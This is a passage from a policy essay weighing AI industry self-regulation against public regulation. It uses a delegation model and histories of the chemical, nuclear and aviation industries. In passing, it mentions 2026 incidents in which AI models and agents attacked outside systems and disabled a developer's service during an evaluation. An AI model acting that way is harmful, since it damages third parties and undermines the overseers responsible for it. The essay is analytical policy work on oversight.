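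But even Raz concedes that expertise alone does not confer authority. A financial adviser may know how someone should save for retirement without being entitled to order her to do it. Raz thinks expertise supports authority when combined with something else, such as a need to coordinate many people. Peter defends him against critics who would give expertise no role, but she adds that political questions are often so complex that people can validly contest anyone's claim to be an expert. Frontier AI is complex in this way, since Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of why its models attacked real systems. A developer's authority is easier to defend in cases like the flight attendant's, such as when an engineer has to shut down a misbehaving model at three in the morning.

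*Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert makes sense as a way to compensate for one's own unreliability, so it stops making sense if much the same unreliability affects the decision to obey. A public that cannot judge whether a model is safe will probably also struggle to judge which developer to believe about it.

### Farmers, doctors and their regulators

*We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, a 2023 opinion article on Today in the Markets, answered Schmidt more bluntly. Its byline gives only the author's posts, but one of them, at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, is a post that Brookings lists for Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. She observes that lawmakers regulate farming, crime fighting and the prescribing of medicine without being experts in them. She writes that the head of JPMorgan would be "laughed out of the room" if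 he told Congress that banks should write the rules against money laundering because finance was too complex for legislators.

Schmidt's defenders can fairly answer that legislators have few people to ask for independent advice about training frontier models, because most of the people who have trained one work for a handful of companies. When legislators regulate medicine, by contrast, they can consult doctors, university pharmacologists and government scientists who do not work for the drug company in question. For farming, they can consult vets and agronomists.

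Anyone who gives this answer abandons step 4, however, because they accept that people without expertise may regulate a field if they have independent advisers. Their only remaining objection is that AI has too few such advisers, which is a version of step 2. The shortage also results partly from law. The US Food and Drug Administration has scientists who understand trial data because companies must hand over the data and Congress pays the scientists. Schaake therefore thinks the first task is to break AI companies' monopoly on information about their own systems.

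### Questions of fact and questions of value

A safety rule for frontier models usually answers both a technical question and a question of value. Suppose testers find that releasing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of a large cyberattack on hospitals from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. That is a technical finding, and the developer may be well placed to make it. But knowing how the model works doesn't help much in deciding whether cheaper software and faster research are worth the extra risk, or whether hospital patients should bear that risk when the benefits go mostly to the developer and its customers.

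How much risk people will accept depends heavily on who bears it and whether they chose it. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, estimated in 1969 that people tolerated roughly a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) uses Starr's later work to criticise the AI industry, arguing that technologists are deciding how much risk society should tolerate, when society should decide this through democratic deliberation.

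The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. When OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June that an evaluation need not stop, they were judging both what the agents were doing and how much danger to outsiders would justify interrupting the work. A legislature cannot make every decision of that kind, but it can say in advance how cautious such decisions should be.

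Altman's October remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" is a value judgement. According to Digital Trends, he also predicts that people will do "orders of magnitude more good stuff than bad stuff" with the technology. OpenAI's records of how people use its models could help to test that prediction, but they cannot settle the value judgement. People who agreed entirely with his prediction could still disagree about which harms to accept, especially if the harm fell on people who got little of the benefit.

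Altman gave this answer when asked where he differed from Amodei. Kanchwala reports in *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits* that Altman saw "a lot of daylight" between their companies on regulation. The companies have similar models and staff, so a difference in technical knowledge probably explains little of the disagreement. It may come partly from different forecasts, but some of it seems to be about values, and neither man has a better claim than anyone else to decide those. Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times, does not trust people like Altman to decide how to balance AI's harms and benefits. Altman was giving an opinion, though, as any citizen may, and his company supports binding law. His remark would be more troubling if OpenAI's opinion were binding.

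Hassabis concedes that some questions are not for technologists alone, but his examples are conveniently ones that can wait: what values to live by, what will give life meaning and how an economy should work once resources are plentiful. Yet the standards body he proposes would have to make value judgments from the start, because it would decide which dangers to test for and what counts as a pass. It might also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories. The only board members he specifies are independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Federal oversight might bring in other people's views, depending on how closely the overseers examined the pass marks.

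Some advocates of private governance recognise that technical knowledge alone can't settle every question about frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the choice of whether to allow open models at the frontier as a matter of "both technocracy and politics". California's SB 53 separates technical from political questions less carefully, since it lets each company decide what level of risk is too high.

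*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. The document has Claude imagine how "a thoughtful senior Anthropic employee" would react, which the article reads as a claim about where the model's values should come from. Anthropic's supporters could say that somebody has to decide, and that Anthropic has at least done so carefully and in public. The article replies that transparency is different from democratic authorisation, and that thinking hard about a decision does not give anyone the right to make it for others. It adds that Anthropic's own research has shown that democratic input into a model's principles can work.

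Experts could measure the risk while public institutions decide how much of it to allow. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) would place important rules in statutes or agency rulemaking because people already expect law to come from there. It also recommends that agencies explain the trade-offs in plain language, revise the rules on a fixed schedule and respond to anyone who petitions for a change. Legislators don't need to be able to read a training log for this to work, but they do need to state openly how much risk they will accept. Legislatures often use vague words like "reasonable" instead.

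### A model of delegation

A practical person might ask what produces the best rules rather than who has a right to decide. Economists have a standard model for this question, which Bengt Holmström introduced in the late 1970s and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed in 1991. In the model, someone with the power to decide (here, a regulator) knows less than a biased expert (here, a developer).

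In a simple model, the possible rules lie on a line from 0, the strictest, to 1, the laxest. The right rule for the public, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. The developer knows θ and the regulator does not. If the rule adopted is *a*, the public loses (*a* − θ)², so a rule twice as far off does four times as much damage. The developer wants a rule laxer than θ by a fixed amount *b*. The regulator knows *b* but cannot pay the developer to be honest.

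If the regulator decides without any information, its best choice is the middle of the line, 1/2. The average loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the developer decides freely, it chooses θ + *b*, and the loss is always *b*². Free delegation is therefore better when *b*² is below 1/12, or *b* is below about 0.29. Below that level, the developer's knowledge reduces the loss by more than the difference between its interests and the public's increases it.

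The regulator can also let the developer choose any rule up to a cap, *c*. When θ is below *c* − *b*, the developer gets its preferred rule and the public loses *b*². When θ is higher, the developer chooses the cap and the public loses (*c* − θ)². Averaging over all values of θ gives

Loss = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

As the cap *c* rises, this loss changes at a rate of *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*. Substituting that cap into the formula gives a loss of *b*² − (4/3)*b*³. With *b* at 0.3, the cap is 0.7 and the loss is 0.090 − 0.036 = 0.054, compared with 0.090 for free delegation and 0.083 for an uninformed decision. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives the same cap but writes it as 1 − 2*b* because he measures rules from a different starting point. Once *b* reaches 0.5, the cap binds whatever the developer knows, so delegation becomes a fixed rule at 1/2.

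The regulator could instead ask for the developer's advice and keep the decision. But the developer has a reason to exaggerate, so the regulator cannot trust precise claims. At best, for the values of *b* used here, the developer can credibly report whether θ is above or below some cut-off *x*. The regulator would then set the rule at *x*/2 after a low report and (1 + *x*)/2 after a high one. At the cut-off, the developer must be indifferent between the two resulting rules, so its preferred rule, *x* + *b*, must be halfway between them, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. If *b* is 0.25 or more, no such cut-off exists and the advice is worthless.

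| How the rule is made | Loss at *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides with no information | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Regulator hears the developer's advice, then decides | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Developer decides freely | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Developer decides, up to the best cap | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
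| Regulator's staff can tell which half θ is in | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Much of the table supports letting developers write the rules. When *b* is 0.1 or 0.2, even free delegation beats taking advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that someone in charge does better by handing control to an informed expert than by consulting him, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes things worse unless the conflict is extreme. This is a reason to be wary of schemes in which a public agency can strike down an industry body's rules, because a developer that expects a veto will tailor its proposals to get past it.

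### What a regulator's own expertise is worth

In the last row of the table, the regulator has a little expertise. Its staff cannot find θ, but they can tell whether it lies in the strict or the lax half of the line. A regulator that picks the middle of the correct half loses 1/48, or about 0.021. When *b* is below 0.25, it can reduce its loss to *b*² − (8/3)*b*³ by letting the developer choose within that half, up to a cap.

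If the developer shared most of the public's interests, with *b* at 0.1, expertise this crude would reduce the loss by only about 0.001 compared with capped delegation. With *b* at 0.3, it would reduce the loss by 0.033, about 25 times as much, and the regulator would no longer need to delegate at all. So the usual argument that an ignorant regulator should delegate holds only if the regulator cannot learn. If it can, it should spend more on learning the further the developer's interests are from the public's. The model leaves out the cost of learning, but on IFP's estimate a large state could easily afford it.

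Mandatory disclosure would have a similar effect. The developer's advice is nearly useless in the model because nobody can check it. A duty to hand over test results, with penalties for falsifying them, would let others check some of that advice.

### Where the model stops

The model assumes that the developer knows θ exactly, but the companies' accounts of the summer's incidents are hard to reconcile with that assumption. If the developer's estimate is typically off by 0.2, the loss from free delegation is *b*² + 0.04, so it beats an uninformed decision only when *b* is below about 0.21.

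Squared loss also treats a rule that is too lax as no worse than one that is equally too strict, which many people would dispute for dangers such as epidemics. If laxity does four times as much damage, an uninformed regulator should choose 1/3 instead of 1/2. The point at which free delegation stops being worthwhile also falls, from 0.29 to 0.19, because a developer with too much freedom always errs on the lax side, while an uninformed regulator sometimes errs on the strict side.

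Whether to release a model is closer to a yes-or-no question than to a choice along a scale. *Accept or Reject* finds that, for yes-or-no questions, an uninformed decision-maker who takes an expert's advice gets the same result as one who lets the expert decide. An agency with the formal power to block a release but no tests of its own might therefore reach the same outcome as if the developer had decided alone.

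The best rule can also depend on what the regulator knows about θ. In one of Jia's examples, two situations are equally likely, and a menu of exactly two permitted rules gives the public its preferred outcome in both, which no cap can do. If models fell neatly into dangerous and harmless ones, a two-tier law would work better than a single limit. But a regulator may have no idea how likely each value of θ is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such a regulator, assuming it wants to limit its worst possible loss. It finds that, among fixed rules, giving the developer free choice is best for any *b* up to 0.5, and a cap does not help. Deep ignorance therefore strengthens the case for trusting developers. The best rule overall sets its limits partly by lottery and has a strict default that the developer may leave only for a distinctly laxer range. At *b* = 0.3,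 it reduces the worst loss only from 0.090 to 0.081.

A regulator rarely knows each company's *b*, but *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a regulator sufficiently averse to large errors should set the same cap for every company. Rules also have to cover several dangers at once. In an example with two issues and a large bias, *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that capping total laxity works better than capping each issue separately, because the developer can use what it knows to choose where to be strict. A public that cares more about epidemics than hacking might still refuse to let a developer offset laxity on one with strictness on the other.

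The most serious omission is that the model takes the public's interest as given. In the model, every set of facts has a right rule, the regulator wants that rule, and only the facts are in doubt. But people disagree about how much risk to accept, and the model provides no way to decide whose answer defines θ. It can help decide how to use experts only after someone with the authority to do so has settled what the rules are for.

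### Capture through information

Real regulators do not always want what the public wants. Dickinson quotes the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This is partly because a company can gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses only a little and seldom notices. Stigler was especially interested in rules that keep out competitors.

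An industry can capture a regulator by overwhelming it with information, without offering it money or jobs. The American legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture in 2010. American agencies generally have to consider the comments people send them on a proposed rule, and they risk losing in court if they ignore an important one. Because the law does little to limit how much anyone submits, a company can send in so much technical material that only other companies can afford to read and answer it. Groups with less money give up, and the agency ends up arguing about details with the industry alone. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which studies how public comments bring evidence to regulators, cites Wagner's article. It also cites an article by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, who found in 2006 that American agencies tended to change their final rules to suit business commenters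 but not others.

This can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe. An official who has heard only one account of a subject will tend to believe it, and if the industry also employs most of the experts, she may never hear another. The problem is therefore likely to be worse for frontier AI than for farming, and worse still if the agency cannot share what it knows. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of research on capture discusses economic models in which a legislature depends on an agency for information about a company. The company gains by keeping the agency quiet, and gains most when nobody else could reveal the same facts. Government testers who see AI models only under non-disclosure agreements are in roughly the agency's position.

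Defenders of self-regulation can also use this research to argue that if regulators come to serve the companies anyway, a public agency adds cost and delay but no independence. Dickinson makes a similar argument, though he would rely on courts instead of companies. He also doubts that officials enforce technology rules evenly.

The delegation model can show when this reply works. Suppose an agency has no information and a bias of its own, *c*. It will choose 1/2 + *c*, and the public will lose 1/12 + *c*². If the agency fully shares the developer's bias, this is the worst arrangement in the model. It is always worse than the *b*² lost by letting the developer write the rule, because the public bears the same bias without the benefit of the developer's knowledge. But if the agency has only half of the developer's bias, it does better than free delegation whenever *b* is above 1/3. If its staff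 can also tell which half of the line θ is in, it does better whenever *b* is above 1/6. In-house expertise can thus make even a partly captured regulator worth having, and it may make officials harder to capture by giving them a second account of the facts.

Captured regulation is worse than self-regulation in one respect, which was Stigler's main concern. Unlike a company's voluntary code, a law written for established companies can keep new competitors out of the market. This is a good reason to be suspicious of licensing rules drafted by the leading laboratories, but a poor reason to let those laboratories write all the rules. Capture is a problem because it lets an industry decide matters that the public should decide, and letting companies write their own rules can have the same result.

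A captured agency is also easier to correct than a company that writes its own rules. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and give reasons for the final one. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a new government can appoint new officials. A company can rewrite its safety policy without publishing a draft or giving reasons, and the public cannot vote out its board. Outside auditors might supply some of the missing scrutiny, but they have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. The record of other industries that governments left to write their own rules can help show how much these differences matter in practice.

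## What happened when other industries regulated themselves

Step 5 of the argument, that self-regulation does better than the alternatives, can be checked against results in other industries. American chemical companies, nuclear power companies and aircraft makers have each taken on work that officials might otherwise have done, partly because they knew more than officials did about their own plants and aircraft. The chemical industry has the best measurements. Since 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic emissions from individual American factories, so researchers can compare companies that promised to do better with those that didn't.

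### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Nash, who has compared codes like this one, observes that trade associations have regulated their members in this way only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

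The usual case for Responsible Care resembles Schmidt's case for self-regulation in AI. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) note in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that the people who run the programme probably have more technical knowledge than the federal workplace-safety agency, and so could design better rules for chemical plants.

The rules chemical companies designed for themselves contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the trade association a report signed by its chief executive. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach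 a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". FINRA, by comparison, can bar a broker from the business.

King and Lenox tested two predictions about such a programme. Some scholars expected it to work without penalties, because executives would shame laggards at meetings, companies would share methods and managers would absorb new norms. Others expected heavy polluters to join to improve their reputations and then do little. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

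Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test could use only companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

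The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. The rate of improvement rose after 1990, but among companies outside Responsible Care, which makes it hard to credit the programme directly. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and others may have turned their attention to non-members, in which case the programme helped indirectly. Lenox gave most of the credit to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

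Comparing members with non-members has a weakness, because companies chose whether to join. If companies whose plants were hard to clean up joined to learn from others, the programme would look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of their later article, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow now has more reason to join Responsible Care, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unconnected with pollution in Louisiana. Differences in emissions at plants like the one in Louisiana are then better evidence of what membership does. The method assumes that Dow doesn't apply in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked this assumption with statistical tests.

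*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found worse results for the programme than King and Lenox had. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, pollution per employee rose under only some of the methods tried, though neither version found an average improvement.

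Joining a programme to reduce pollution could increase it if, as King and Lenox had suggested, membership works as a kind of insurance. A member can point to the programme when campaigners complain or someone sues, and outsiders find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all of them have signed the same code. With less outside pressure, a manager has less reason to spend money on scrubbers.

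The same two economists also produced the best evidence in the programme's favour. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. A different statistical method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved about $180 million a year.

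These results are compatible if companies follow a code when it serves their own interests. An explosion wrecks the company's plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. In the delegation model, *b* was small for explosions and larger for pollution. The industry's expertise was much the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why self-regulation seems to have worked for explosions and failed for pollution.

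### Adding outside certifiers

King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this might need penalties from "informed outsiders". Critics had already shown that outsiders could find out little. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

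The association changed course in 2002, when it approved certification by independent third parties. Members had to start obtaining certificates in 2005, and the first round finished at the end of 2007. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions, although it should have met the main objection to the old programme. Li and colleagues studied 1,460 plants over almost the same period and found no significant effect on accidents either. They also could not find the programme's earlier safety benefit in these later years. They suspect that the benefit was limited to the first members or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

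Studies like these can miss a small effect, but they give little support to the idea that an outside certificate is enough. One likely reason is that the certifiers assessed a company's management system, and a company with a well-organized system can still set modest targets. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also cite studies in which plants improved after certification under ISO 14001, an international standard that is also for management systems. But those plants had asked to be certified, while Responsible Care required it of every member. Companies that seek out an auditor may be the ones already prepared to change.

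### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and many people regard it as the most successful case of industry self-regulation. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of INPO based on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and an extraordinary transformation after it.

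INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced operators borrowed from other companies, who know where a plant is likely to cut corners because they have run one. INPO then grades the plant, and chief executives learn at meetings with their peers how their plants compare. A bad grade is embarrassing, and it can also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's findings into account. Membership is formally voluntary, but according to Devanney, who writes a strongly pro-nuclear blog, an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

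The companies also had unusually good reasons to worry about each other, which is why Rees calls them hostages of each other. Another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. It could also have cost every owner money, because the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, requires all reactor owners to help pay if one of them has an accident whose costs exceed its own insurance.

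Even so, INPO's peer pressure sometimes failed. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors to act, and the company's top executives left. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Companies that ignored INPO's advice risked NRC intervention.

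Researchers find it harder to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because nearly every company joined at once, leaving no group of non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this problem for concentrated industries in general. The NRC was also tightening its own rules after the accident. No American reactor has since had an accident as serious, but such accidents were rare before INPO too. Neither INPO nor the NRC noticed that acid had eaten almost through the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers there discovered it in 2002.

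The NRC was not especially impressive either. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least 62 plants, some of them for problems that the NRC had declared resolved as early as 1978. Devanney, who thinks nuclear power has too much regulation, dismisses the NRC's inspectors as "paperwork pushers". If both critics are even partly right, INPO got useful support from a regulator with serious weaknesses. The NRC needed the legal power to close a plant and enough knowledge to recognise when a warning was serious, but it did not have to understand every plant as well as INPO did, because INPO could tell it where to look. That is much less demanding than writing every rule unaided, so step 2 is less damaging to the case for public regulation than it first appears.

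### Boeing and the work of the regulator

The FAA must certify every aircraft design and can refuse to, so aircraft makers do not fully regulate themselves. But the FAA lets the manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. For decades it chose these employees individually. Under a system it created in 2005, approved companies select and manage them.

The 737 MAX tested this system severely. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. When that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

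The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in a September 2020 report that Boeing had possessed much of the relevant knowledge. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when the software activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis nevertheless assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test. Boeing also had a strong financial reason to present the new software as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots.

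In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who represented the FAA inside the company. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they had at times felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to results the committee obtained. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings, but they depend less on any one customer than Boeing's representatives did on their employer.

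Defenders of delegation say that the FAA had no practical choice. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. Those figures are plausible, and they suggest that delegation began because the FAA lacked staff and money, which is different from being unable to learn the work. The government could have hired some of those employees and delegated only routine work.

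Delegation then seems to have made the shortage worse. An FAA engineer who reviews a company's checks instead of examining designs gets less practice at examining them and has less reason to stay. By the time of the crashes, the FAA office responsible for Boeing had a few dozen people overseeing roughly 1,500 Boeing employees. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that FAA staff had known too little about the software to assess it independently. Marchant describes this process, in which an agency relies on the industry's experts and ends up with fewer of its own.

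But missing expertise was only part of the problem. The House investigators also described cases in which the FAA's specialists understood a danger and their managers overruled them in Boeing's favour. In one, FAA experts wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. Hiring more engineers would not have helped, because the managers could have overruled them too. CAISI's evaluations seem to have been overruled in much the same way in June 2026.

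Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law still let manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but it gave the agency a say in choosing them, assigned them advisers within the agency and made it an offence for their managers to interfere with their work. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about flight controls, and restricted the FAA's power to delegate work on critical new features before the agency had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would behave. Congress evidently believed that officials could understand these systems if the law required companies to disclose the relevant information.

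Aviation's overall safety record is still very good. Between February 2009 and January 2025, American passenger airlines carried billions of people without a major fatal crash, while manufacturers did much of the FAA's checking for it. The run ended with a collision involving an army helicopter, not because a certifier had missed a flaw. The record is not all due to delegation, because pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also contribute to safe flying. Delegation can at least be compatible with a high standard of safety, provided the agency knows which parts of a design to review itself, but with the MAX the FAA had to rely on Boeing to identify those parts.

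### When companies keep their promises

Each of these histories covers one industry, and much else was happening at the time. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined the same problem across many American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations could avoid much of the usual penalty. In return, they committed to policing themselves, and Short and Toffel studied which of them kept that commitment.

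Companies kept their promises more often when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and less often when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful where managers already want to comply, but that "it cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

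There are two possible explanations for why companies that promise to regulate themselves under threat are less likely to keep the promise. They may sign only to satisfy an inspector, then forget the promise once the inspector has gone. Or the companies that volunteer without being threatened may differ from the rest, since they are probably more conscientious already. Neither explanation makes enforcement unnecessary. Regular inspection of every company appears to support self-regulation, while suddenly demanding promises after a scandal does not.

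The poor results for habitual offenders are a more serious problem, because self-regulation seems to work best for the companies that need it least. *Policing pollution*, the Australian Institute of Criminology's study of Responsible Care, concludes that most companies may comply voluntarily only if the minority who would otherwise free-ride are forced to comply. A careful company will not keep paying for precautions if a careless rival undercuts it.

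Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite had built a theory around this difficulty in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that regulators should begin with persuasion, because many companies will cooperate and harsh treatment can make cooperative managers resentful. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves to warnings, then to fines, and finally to suspending or revoking its licence. They drew this sequence as a pyramid because most cases should end near the base and very few should reach the top. The threat of severe penalties gives companies a reason to cooperate while the regulator is still using persuasion.

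Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed enforced self-regulation, in which each company would write rules for its own circumstances, a public agency would approve them, and the law would punish any company that broke its own rules. California's SB 53 partly follows this model, but it doesn't require an official to approve a developer's framework first. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to see the same information as the regulator and take part in the bargaining. In AI, that might mean giving an organisation like METR a legal right to the records it now receives by agreement.

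Trying persuasion before penalties works only if the regulator notices when persuasion has failed. An agency that cannot tell a cooperative company from a deceptive one will keep trying to persuade both.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later wrote that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure from campaigners or a government, clear and impartial evaluation (often by third parties), and a forum for revising the rules. The three industries suggest a similar list, plus the number of companies and the relationship between them. Three cases cannot show which condition matters most, and anyone who draws up a list after seeing the results can make it fit them.

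| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 took part | Few, and regulation limited competition between them | Two giants in fierce competition |
| Shared reputation | Yes, but members could benefit without doing the work | Very strong, with shared liability | Weak, since Airbus could gain from Boeing's troubles |
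| Observable failures | Emissions were public, but companies' efforts were not | INPO's inspectors could see them | Boeing's staff saw the problem and the FAA did not |
| Credible public threat | Environmental law applied, but no agency enforced the code | The NRC could close a plant | The FAA could refuse a certificate, if it knew why it should |

Frontier AI has even fewer leading companies than nuclear power, which should make self-regulation easier. Their chief executives could all meet in one room, and each would notice if another stayed away. But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in their own territories at prices that public officials approved, so they lost nothing by teaching each other to run reactors more safely. AI developers compete for the same customers, and much of what they know about training models is valuable because their rivals don't know it. American competition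 law also restricts how far rivals may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, which King and Lenox give as one reason for the chemical association's leniency. And an American association would have no power over developers in China or American companies that chose not to join.

Frontier developers partly share a reputation. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so one company's accident can make another more careful. A serious enough accident might lead governments to restrict every frontier developer. Ordinarily, though, a company with a better safety record than its rivals can advertise the difference, as Airbus might. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes a drawback of shared reputation. Since a failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave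 the expensive precautions to the others.

The law made each nuclear company liable for accidents at the others, so none could easily leave safety to the rest. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, requiring frontier developers to contribute to the damages when one of them causes a disaster. This would give them a financial reason to inspect each other, which they already have the skill to do. Their combined contributions could cover a hacked hospital but might not cover an epidemic, and well-run companies would object to paying for badly run ones.

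Failures at frontier developers are hard to see. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because federal law required members and non-members alike to report their emissions, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent record, and even the victims of the 2026 intrusions did not always notice them. An industry body with INPO's access could detect more of these failures, but it would have to examine internal models, where most of these incidents occurred, and continue its checks between releases.

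The events of July also fit the chemical industry's pattern, in which companies took more care over accidents that hurt themselves than over pollution that hurt their neighbours. OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert about the message board, but opened a security incident when agents knocked out one of the company's own services. One case proves little, and the staff did not yet know what the message board meant. But developers have stronger commercial reasons to stop their agents from wrecking their own systems than to look for harm to people outside the company. Those people would suffer almost all the harm from the dangers that worry legislators most, such as a model's help with a biological weapon.

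Whether a developer faces a credible public threat depends on where it does business. The European Commission now has the powers to make one. In the United States, frontier developers will remember the export-control order of June, but it followed no published standard, and a company can't avoid a penalty by behaving well if it doesn't know what behaviour leads to one. Short and Toffel's results suggest that routine surveillance of every developer would do more to make companies keep their promises, but CAISI has no legal right to carry it out.

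An American AI association could still report its worst members to the government, as INPO did. It would first have to be willing, and INPO's members had Three Mile Island fresh in their minds. It would also need a government body that could act on the report. California's penalties are trivial for a leading developer, and no federal agency has a settled procedure for stopping a dangerous model that is comparable to the NRC's power to close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

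## How frontier developers have kept their own rules

Frontier developers have made public safety promises since 2023, and their record of keeping them is the most direct evidence on step 5. Rost included these promises among his six cases because they are what governs the most capable models, though he considered them the weakest design in his sample. Companies wrote many of them loosely, so people often disagree about whether a company has broken one.

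### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

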